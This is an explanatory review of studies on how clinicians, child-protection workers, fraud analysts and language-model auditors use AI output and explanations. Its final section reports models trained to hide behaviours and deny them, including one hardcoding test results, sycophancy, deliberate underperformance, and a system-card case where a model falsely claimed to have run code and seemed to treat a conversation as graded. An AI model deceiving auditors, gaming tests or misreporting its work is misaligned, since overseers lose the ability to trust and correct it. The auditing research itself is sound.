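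### Seeing the model's answer first

If physicians resist wrong advice because they have already formed an opinion, they should resist it less when they see the advice first. Xu and colleagues found some signs of this. Among physicians who received rationales, the share classed as deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher when the model's output came first. Among lay people, the average increase across the four kinds of assistance was 8.4 percentage points.

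*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department (Columbia DBMI), presents this as the weak point in physicians' resistance to wrong answers, but the evidence is thin. With about 19 physicians in each group, 19 percentage points is three or four people. The increases among lay people were not significant after the researchers controlled for other differences (p = 0.067 to 0.170).

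Whether participants first answered before or after seeing the model's output made no clear difference to final accuracy in either population. But those who answered before seeing it could still see the output when they gave their final answer, while the others gave theirs after the researchers had hidden it and asked them to reconsider. Hiding the output and asking them to reconsider may have undone some of the effect of seeing it early.

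Deciding before seeing an AI's advice does not necessarily make people more sceptical of it. In *Painting the Black Box White*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists to read 20 electrocardiograms with a simulated AI system that gave the wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases. Trust in such systems rose significantly among the readers who diagnosed each case before seeing the advice. The rise among those who saw the advice first was not statistically significant, but the two groups ended with similar levels of trust.

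### Written reasons and heat maps on chest X-rays

Physicians who can do a task moderately well without help provide a better test of over-reliance, because they have correct answers to abandon. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) deliberately recruited such people: 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, a model suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The participant then said whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestion came alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both, for 20 X-rays each.

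On average, the type of explanation did not significantly affect accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants given only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those given a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both. This is stronger evidence than the skin experiment provides that written explanations can mislead people with medical training.

Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can contain true statements about an X-ray and still support the wrong diagnosis, because different conditions can look alike. When the facts were relatively accurate but the suggestion was wrong, participants with written explanations were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than participants with no explanation. A clinician therefore has to check each statement in an explanation against the image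 and also consider whether the same findings would fit another diagnosis.

Participants were fairly tolerant of false statements in text. When the model's suggestion was right but its explanation was factually poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heat map, because a poor heat map made them more likely to reject the suggestion than poor text did. This sensitivity to poor heat maps helped when the model was wrong, because a heat map that highlighted an irrelevant area gave them a reason to doubt the suggestion.

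Combining text and a map worked best when right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong suggestions came with poor ones. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both than with no explanation, and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. This may be because the text named something to look for and the map showed where to look, so participants could more easily notice when the two didn't match.

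The participants did not realise that text alone was a problem, and over three-quarters ranked it first or second of the four. They thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with written explanations, although the same classifier produced the suggestions for both.

### How much does experience protect clinicians?

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities such as fractures in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants judged the images first without AI, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI model's verdict. The model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, and it gave one of its wrong answers with 99.3% confidence.

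The students said they had changed their minds in 23.5% of cases after the heat map and 32.7% after the verdict, compared with 14.3% and 19.3% for the radiographers. When the verdict was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points (from 59.0% to 49.4%), more than twice the radiographers' drop of 4.3 points (from 68.6% to 64.3%). When the verdict was right, both groups improved by a similar amount (13.0 and 14.7 points).

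We would hope to see this pattern in experts, but the numbers are small. The radiographers gave only 39 final answers on examinations that the model got wrong, so a fall of 4.3 points is fewer than two answers. The researchers also scored the unaided judgements by image and the final ones by whole examination, which could account for some of the change.

The experiment also can't show what the heat maps contributed to over-reliance, because everyone saw one before the model's answer. Among students, accuracy fell after the heat map both when the model was wrong (from 59.0% to 53.3%) and when it was right (from 44.3% to 40.8%). If the students had used the maps to infer the model's answer and then followed it, their accuracy should have risen when the model was right. They seem to have found the maps confusing.

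In the electrocardiogram study by Cabitza and colleagues, experience also affected trust. The residents' trust rose significantly over the 20 cases, but the specialists' did not, although both groups had seen the same wrong diagnoses. A cardiologist had written the explanations, and 40% were incorrect or not fully relevant. The first five cases all had correct advice and correct explanations, which may have given the residents a good impression that lasted despite later mistakes. In the radiography experiment, trust fell by 0.7 points out of 5 in both groups, perhaps because the model was wrong so often.

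In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung disease with a conversational AI system. They varied the model's reliability and whether it explained its reasoning with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The physicians trusted highlighted text most (4.17 out of 5) and tables least (3.02), but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats.

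The physicians were right in 97.5% of cases with the more reliable version of the system and 95.5% with the less reliable one. They saw 440 cases with each version, so they made only about nine more errors with the less reliable one. They had up to 90 seconds to study each patient's records before they saw the advice, and then chose from three diagnoses. With so few errors to compare, the experiment could hardly have detected a format that encouraged over-reliance. It also had no condition without an explanation.

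The physicians took longer per case when the system was less reliable, 102 seconds compared with 88. The increase was 28 seconds with decision trees but only six with tables. Chu and colleagues suggest that the physicians spent the extra time verifying the advice. If so, they checked more with some formats than with others, even though nearly all of their final answers were right.

Physicians' accuracy was close to the bottom of the scale in the skin experiment and close to the top in this one, so neither is strong evidence of how experts respond to a persuasive mistake. In the two experiments in between, on chest X-rays and broken bones, clinicians followed wrong advice. Experience probably reduces this risk, as it did in the skin cancer experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, but there is little reason to think it removes the risk on cases the clinician finds difficult.

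### Why do explanations persuade?

Xu and colleagues think written rationales persuade lay people partly because the rationales are fluent. A rationale connects what is visible in the image to a diagnosis in confident, readable prose, whereas readers have to interpret a heat map or compare similar images themselves. If fluency is the reason, text should persuade more than pictures even when its content is poor, and should most affect people who cannot check it. The results for lay people fit this explanation, as does readers' tolerance of false statements in written explanations of chest X-rays.

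However, the rationales in the skin experiment were not very fluent, because the researchers had asked GPT-4V for short bullet points. Lay people read a list of criteria rather than a connected story. The clinicians who read chest X-rays also did not accept the text to save time. They took an average of 42.8 seconds per image with written explanations and 36.0 seconds without, although some of the extra time went to reading the text.

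Xu and colleagues also suggest that people anchor on a feature that the rationale names. Someone who reads "irregular border" then sees an ambiguous edge as irregular. If so, a rationale is most misleading when its statements are nearly true, because the reader can find what it describes. It should also influence people more if they read it before forming their own impression.

The chest X-ray results support the first prediction, since factually sound explanations of wrong suggestions increased agreement. The skin experiment gave a similar result. When the model was wrong and dermatologists had rated the explanations as good, lay people did 12 points worse with rationales than with heat maps (p = 0.033). With explanations they had rated as poor, the gap was 4.6 points and could have been due to chance. The evidence on the second prediction is the 19-point rise in deference among physicians,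 which rests on three or four people.

Anchoring would be a problem for any expert who uses explanations to direct her attention. The reader in this example does examine the border, but she goes wrong because the rationale has influenced what she sees there. Examining it protects her only if she knows what an irregular border looks like well enough to reject a wrong description, or can use a test, such as a biopsy, whose result does not depend on her expectations.

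The last account is that people respond to the presence of a reason, whatever it contains. Cabitza and colleagues call explanations "placebic" when they sound like reasons but carry no information. DHInsights interprets the lay results this way. If this account is right, an empty explanation should increase agreement about as much as a detailed one. The hotel review experiment gives this some support, since random highlights helped almost as much as real ones.

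Zewe also reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint has more limited figures, which show that when the model was right and the explanations were poor, rationales raised accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than similar images. That fits the view that an explanation's content matters little, but the result for good explanations of wrong predictions suggests that it matters a lot. Both results come from a set of eight comparisons, so neither deserves much weight.

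The difference between kinds of explanation is harder to reconcile with this account. When the model was wrong, adding a heat map to the prediction lowered lay people's performance by only 0.7 points, while adding a rationale lowered it by 6.5. If the presence of an explanation were enough to make people accept a wrong answer, the heat map should have done similar harm, unless people do not think of a heat map as a reason.

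Part of the difference may be how strongly each explanation supported the prediction. A heat map shows which area influenced the model but not why that area indicates melanoma. The similar images all carried the predicted diagnosis, and the rationales listed only points in its favour. The losses increased in the same order, from heat maps to similar images to rationales. A lay person may reasonably take such a list as evidence, because she may not know that the system would have produced an equally tidy list for the opposite diagnosis. A dermatologist is more likely to know that many harmless moles share some feature with melanoma.

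An experiment could distinguish between these accounts by giving some people an empty rationale, such as a statement that the mole has features typical of melanoma, and others a bare list of named features. If the mere presence of a reason persuades people, the empty rationale should work as well as a full one. If people anchor on features, the bare list should have most of the full rationale's effect and the empty rationale very little. If fluency is the cause, fluent prose should persuade more than the bare list.

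## How do child protection workers and fraud analysts use model output?

Most child protection tools show workers a risk score with little or no explanation. Studies of these tools therefore test whether a score alone can change what professionals examine before they decide. Unlike most of the clinical experiments, these studies concern real decisions, and some measured what happened to the children afterwards. They cannot show what an explanation would have added. The best comparison for that comes from an online retailer, where fraud analysts worked with a score alone and with a score plus an explanation.

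In the United States, teachers, police officers and others report suspected child abuse or neglect to a hotline. The agency then decides, often within minutes, which families to investigate, using the caller's report and any records it has on the family. These records may be long and disorganised. Several counties use models that condense them into a score from 1 to 20, where a high score usually means the child is likely to enter foster care within two years.

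### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals (reports to the agency). The researchers randomly divided the households into two groups, and social workers could see the scores of children in only one group.

Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning. After someone read out the caller's report, a team member looked up the scores, and the team talked until everyone agreed whether to send an investigator. The screen showed each child's score and the matching chance of foster care, from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20, but not the reasons for the score. The workers knew that the model used the family's history and ignored the new allegation. They could look up nearly all of that history themselves,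 so the score mainly saved them work, as a heat map does for a radiologist who already has the whole scan.

In the February 2026 version of the paper, children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The earlier version reported a 29% reduction. The newer figure is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068), and its margin of error runs from about a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Much of this improvement may have come from a few children in great danger. With scores available, the share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, a difference of about 20 children, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

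The teams investigated about 30% of referrals whether or not they had scores, and having scores did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often, so the scores evidently did not settle the decisions. But the teams did choose different children when they had scores. Investigators, who did not have the tool themselves, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had scores, compared with 6% when it did not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer harm-related hospital visits later when the teams had scores.

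Teams also investigated some families less often when they had scores. Without scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar risk, but with scores they investigated both groups at about the same rate. The true size of this change is very uncertain because only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had just over 20 children.

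Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favour the model, this would have done no better than the teams with scores, partly because the teams had become better at judging high-scoring cases. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above average with it (p = 0.070 for the difference).

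### Did the score change what the teams examined?

In the earlier version of their paper, Grimon and Mills attributed the improvement to closer scrutiny of information that complemented the score. They keep this explanation in the February 2026 version but call the evidence for it suggestive. The evidence comes from notes that teams typed during their discussions. When scores were available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings, other children or custody (p = 0.059), and 4.3 points more likely to include words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills also used software to sort the notes into 131 topics, but the topics predicted which teams had seen a score only slightly better than chance.

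These word counts are a loose measure of attention. The tool lists a separate score for every child, and the note-taker usually copied the scores down, which could by itself increase mentions of an "older child" or a "sibling". The time words include "past" and "prior", which refer to the history that the score already summarises, and "new" and "current", which refer to the allegation that the score leaves out. A rise in their total therefore does not show that teams shifted their attention from the history to the allegation.

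Nearly all of the improvement was in difficult referrals, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear". This is further evidence that the score spared workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, since we would expect that to help most where they needed the effort for something else.

It is less clear that the particular number mattered. For 11% of the children in the group with scores, the tool was down when the team tried to look up the score. These children did no better than those in the group without scores, so the habit of checking was apparently not enough. But Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the family's history. Showing workers some wrong scores would test this, but it would be hard to justify when real children are at risk.

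### When the scores were wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its tool in August 2016. A software fault caused some database queries to return zeros in place of a family's real history, so workers sometimes saw wrong scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen for 10,946 referrals. Most of the errors were small.

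The workers paid attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 77% of the referrals that it should have marked as highest risk, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. But they did not simply follow its scores. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as for a similar referral with the same correct score and no error. Workers who relied on the displayed score would have investigated these families less often. The investigations also seem to have been justified, because they were more likely to end with the agency offering services or reopening an earlier case.

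The errors were not random, and the affected families may have been in more serious trouble, in ways that the workers could see and the correct score did not fully reflect. We therefore can't conclude that a low score made workers more vigilant. Still, the workers must have been using something besides the displayed score. They had the caller's report and the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. Many had also done the job before the tool existed and were used to reading those records.

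Choosing referrals by score alone would also have widened the racial gap in investigations. Both before and after the tool was introduced, workers investigated referrals involving Black children about 9 percentage points more often than other referrals. If the county had investigated the same number of referrals but chosen them by score, the gap would have been 15 points. An earlier version of *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that introducing the tool narrowed the gap, whereas Fogliato and colleagues found no change.

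Workers showed one sign of over-relying on the tool. If a child's predicted risk of foster care was 18 or higher, the tool displayed a flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. This flag appeared by mistake on 41 referrals. Workers tended to investigate these more often than similar referrals without a flag, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. The numbers are too small to be sure, but a flag that makes it harder to decline an investigation may influence workers more than a score does.

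Some explanation of the score might have helped workers in Allegheny. The tool made two predictions for each child, one of foster care and one of a further referral, and displayed only the highest number for the whole family. A worker who saw 17 could not tell from the number which prediction it represented. The county's human services department says in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions dropped the prediction of further referrals, because a family could score highly on it without any serious abuse or neglect.

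### What workers said about the scores

Notes and decisions give only indirect evidence of how workers use a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used more direct evidence, transcripts of 41 team meetings recorded in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The meetings covered 207 referrals, only some of which had scores. When there was a score, the team was supposed to discuss the family and reach an assessment before looking at it.

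When the score agreed with the team's view, the workers said so and moved on, never questioning it. Scores in the middle of the 1-to-20 range frustrated them because they had to decide whether to investigate. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another team shrugged at an 8. The screen also showed how likely foster care was at each score, but the teams discussed only the score. This may have misled them about the 8. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of entering foster care, so an 8 meant low risk even though it was near the middle of the scale.

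When the score contradicted them, workers usually explained the disagreement away. Some of their reasons were good. In defending a decision not to investigate a child who scored 19, they said that the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them. They also pointed out that the model did not use the current report. Other reasons were guesses. One worker thought a score was low because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. The tool gave no explanation, so the workers made up their own. A list of the factors behind the score would have corrected the mistake about the drink-driving charge, but it might not have changed the decision, since a worker looking for reasons to dismiss a score could find them in a list as well.

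Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, and in both it directed workers' attention back to facts they already had. In the first, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, one worker returned to the child's cuts, which might or might not have come from scratching, and urged the others to take that uncertainty seriously. In the second, a team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open referral for the child. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable enough to contact the colleagues handling that referral and make sure they knew of the new allegation.

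Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), which they take to confirm that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. This is weak evidence on its own, because high-scoring children in Grimon and Mills's trial were also no more likely to be investigated, yet having the scores appears to have improved the teams' choices. The transcripts are more convincing because they show workers seeing a score and keeping their decision.

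The score seems to have mattered more in one county than in the other, perhaps because of when teams saw it. The Douglas County teams looked at it after forming a view, which they mostly defended. In the trial, teams saw the score before their main discussion, when it could still affect which questions they asked. But the counties also differed in other ways, and some Douglas County workers admitted they had not read the training materials. No study has tested the effect of timing by itself.

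### Where decisions followed the score more closely

A second randomised trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), found a different pattern. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Some supervisors' case records included a risk score. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the trial found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

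In the Colorado trial, by contrast, neither investigations nor services increased for high-scoring children. The Northampton result could mean that supervisors accepted a high score as enough reason to act, or that a high score led them to read the file more carefully and they often found a child in danger. Counts of placements and services would be much the same in both cases.

The two trials also measured success differently. Fewer reports of maltreatment are encouraging, but foster care placements might reduce reports even if some were unnecessary, because the children have left the households that callers were worried about. In Colorado, repeat reports fell by about 5%, which could easily be chance, although hospital records suggested that children were safer. Grimon and Mills consider repeat reports a noisy measure, partly for this reason.

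A third study found that scores mainly affected decisions about low-risk referrals. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical limitation in a large western county, whose software could display scores in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. (Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial.) In about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, teams with scores investigated fewer low-risk referrals and more often chose a less intrusive kind of investigation. They treated higher-risk referrals much as before.

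These effects were small and faded over time. Workers may have stopped paying attention to the scores once the novelty wore off, as intensive care staff told Rahman and colleagues they expected to do with explanations. Or workers may have learned from the scores which referrals were low-risk and begun to apply that knowledge in the afternoons too, which would also have narrowed the difference between the two sessions even though the tool was still having an effect.

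### A score with and without an explanation

None of these studies compared a score alone with a score and an explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did, with three professional fraud analysts who reviewed orders for a large online retailer. The retailer's model gave each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved most orders below 500 and declined most above 617, which left the analysts with the uncertain ones in between. An analyst could approve an order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

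The analysts judged 500 past orders under each of seven conditions. They saw only the order data in the first condition, the data and the score in the second, and the data, the score and an explanation in the last five. Each explanation listed six features, in green if they pointed towards a legitimate order and red if they pointed towards fraud. Three of these five conditions used the common feature attribution methods LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) and TreeInterpreter. The other two used fake explanations, which listed either random features or obviously irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the order.

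The researchers wanted a measure of correctness that reflected the retailer's interests. With the costs they assumed, declining a legitimate $100 order loses $80 in present and future sales, and approving a fraudulent one loses $300. The measure, which they call percent dollar regret, is then

regret = (0.8 × legitimate orders declined + 3 × fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × all legitimate orders)

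where each term is the total dollar value of those orders. The 4 in the denominator reflects the assumption that a satisfied customer will later spend three times as much again.

| What the analysts saw | Seconds per order | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 79.2 | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 51.3 | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
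| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 56.3 | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 62.2 | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

With the score, the analysts spent 28 fewer seconds on each order and escalated less than half as many orders as they did without it. They also became more accurate, but only because they declined fewer legitimate orders. They caught no more fraud, and because missing fraud is the more expensive mistake, regret barely changed.

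Adding explanations did not significantly improve any of these results. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts down by 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter by 14. But the analysts felt surer of their decisions with real explanations than with the score alone. They were less confident with the fake explanations and rated the information much lower, so they could tell that something was wrong with it. Yet their decisions were about as good with fake explanations as with real ones.

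The analysts always worked without the score first, so some of the gain in speed may have come from practice. Practice would not explain why they then slowed down when explanations appeared, although they may have needed time to get used to a new screen. With only three analysts, the results may also depend on their habits, but no others were available for the job.

### Why an earlier experiment found a benefit

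In 2021, Jesus and colleagues tested the same three explanation methods with the same three analysts and concluded that explanations improved accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusion to simplifications in the earlier design. Half of the orders in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the orders analysts review in practice. The analysts could not escalate an order, and the researchers counted every mistake equally, regardless of the order's value. The experiment also used fewer orders per condition and no fake explanations.

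These are good reasons to prefer the later experiment, but they do not fully explain the reversal. Counting mistakes equally would not have made the explanations look helpful in 2024, since accuracy was about the same with them as with the score alone. A different mix of orders would not have helped either if the analysts had behaved the same way. At their 2024 error rates, accuracy on a set of orders that is half fraudulent would be about 69% with the score alone and 64% to 65% with the three real explanations. The analysts may have behaved differently in 2021 because they saw fraud so often or had to choose between two answers, or the earlier result may have been partly chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all of these features at once, so we cannot tell from their experiment which mattered.

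### What the analysts wanted from an explanation

The fraud analysts already had the addresses, the purchased items, the customer's location and the history of the card or account. An explanation listing six of the model's features added to their reading and replaced none of this information. It also did not show whether an unusual feature had mattered in earlier cases. In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for that kind of context, such as how the highlighted features compared with past decisions.

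The fraud analysts also suggested using the explanations to change the screen, so that it would draw their attention to the relevant records and save them time. An analyst might then see a mismatch between the billing address and the customer's location first, and could check it without reading a list of scores. The experiment did not test such a screen.

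## How do people who audit language models use explanations of them?

Auditors of language models want to learn whether a model does anything its developers did not intend, and why, while clinicians and fraud analysts use a model's explanation to learn about something other than the model, such as a patient or an order. A faithful explanation would answer the auditors' question, so they have a better reason than clinicians to let an explanation settle it. They can also test an explanation better, because they can change the model's input, or part of the model, and run it again as often as they like.

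### What auditors look at

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks these activations down into features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers, or another language model, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature by what the passages seem to have in common, such as "criticism of government". The label is an interpretation and may be wrong. Some newer tools instead use a language model trained to describe the activations in a sentence or two.

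An attribution graph shows which features led to a particular output. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph might run from the word "Dallas" to a feature labelled "Texas" and then to the answer "Austin", with an estimate of how strongly each step influenced the next. To check the graph, an auditor could replace the Texas feature with one for California. If the graph is right, the answer should change to "Sacramento". If it stays "Austin", the model has another route to the answer, or the label is wrong.

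Auditors can also ask a model why it gave an answer. Getting this written rationale, called a self-explanation, requires no access to the model's internals.

### From a lead to a finding

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours for auditors to find. They made four versions for each of 14 behaviours and trained every version not to admit to its behaviour. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the results show how a tool affects an investigation but not how a person would use it.

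One of the behaviours is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears when a user brings up specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent identified the behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems. They did not show whether the model favoured regulation or treated AI differently from other industries. The agent learned both by questioning the model about AI policy until its answers revealed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

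Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Tools that work on the model's internals didn't help the agent find this, but a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation did. The invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tried presenting itself as a user from various AI companies, and the favouritism appeared. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

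In both cases the agent confirmed the lead by changing the input. The results of changing the model's internals can be harder to interpret. One tool in the benchmark adds an "honesty" direction, calculated from the difference between honest and dishonest responses, to the activations. Models altered this way often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. An auditor who strengthens a feature and then sees the suspected behaviour therefore has to check that she did not cause it. She can weaken the feature in an unaltered model to see whether the behaviour fades, and check that a random change of the same size does not have the same effect.

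### Do the tools work better than plain questioning?

Teams of people have also searched for planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, access to a model's inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. The number of successful teams does not measure how much any one tool contributed, because a team that knows the answer cannot repeat the search without the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent because it can start each search without knowing the answer.

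They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's turn, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the model's answer, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
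| Any of these three techniques without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| The honesty direction | 22.3% |

The best tools were ways of questioning the model more widely, without explaining its internals. The five tools that read or alter internals, including the honesty direction, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between 3.5 and 3.8 points on models with a stronger form of training against admissions. Over all 56 models, these gains and losses roughly cancel out. The honesty direction accounts for much of the loss. The published figures imply that the other four tools beat plain chat by about three points on average.

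The benefit was small, and it disappeared on the models that concealed their behaviour best, where auditors most need help. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because this kind of narrow training leaves clear traces in a model's internals.

The agent could make ten guesses in each run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The success rates therefore measure how well a tool supplies leads. An auditor with ten hypotheses would still have to work out which one was true.

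Following leads also uses up an auditor's attention. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They were better at detecting a model that defers to users even when the users are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at detecting one that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

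The agent sometimes failed to make use of good leads. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A human auditor who knew how programmers cheat on tests might have linked those features to the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools, but their benchmark doesn't measure how much experienced people would gain.

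### Can a model explain itself?

An accurate self-explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers. They saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

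The explanations made people much more confident but barely more accurate. They helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question. Without such a rule, they could mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous.

AI systems seem to get more from self-explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models predict the answers of 18 others on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in at most two characteristics. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

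gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%.

Much of this gain did not depend on the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the unrelated model's explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The small remainder is evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings.

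These results may not carry over to people. Hong and Roth tested AI judges as well as volunteers. Accuracy improved by about 30 points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one, but by only two points for the volunteers. The AI judges could decline to guess, which may account for some of their improvement. On the questions both answered, the AI judge and the volunteers made the same prediction only about 60% of the time.

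An auditor also cares more about exceptions than averages. Between 5% and 15% of the time, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It answered that the car should continue, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it answered that the car should swerve. The swap showed that the sex of the victims mattered, which someone who accepted the stated principle would have missed.

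An auditor can also ask for an explanation that is easy to test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model name a small edit to the input that would change its answer, then checks whether it does. One run is not enough, because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises existing tests of faithfulness for ignoring this variation.

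### Interpretability findings in system cards

AI developers publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a model before releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It uses descriptions of the model's activations to look for discrepancies between the model's internal state and its words. An AI investigator examined transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model, that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged. Claude grouped the results, and people reviewed them.

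In one transcript, the model, which had no means of running code, rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version won decisively "in my runs". The descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". An auditor can establish from the transcript alone that the report was false, since there were no runs. The descriptions add evidence that the model was not simply mistaken.

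In another transcript, the model behaved well throughout a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on it. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Without the descriptions, an auditor would have counted the transcript as a straightforward example of good conduct.

Anthropic noted that these and similar patterns had also appeared in earlier models, and concluded that none of them indicated a significant misalignment concern. But a pattern can appear in earlier models and still be harmful. The card does not report altering any of these internal states to see whether the model's behaviour changed. The findings directed the reviewers to particular transcripts, and the reviewers settled the question by reading them.

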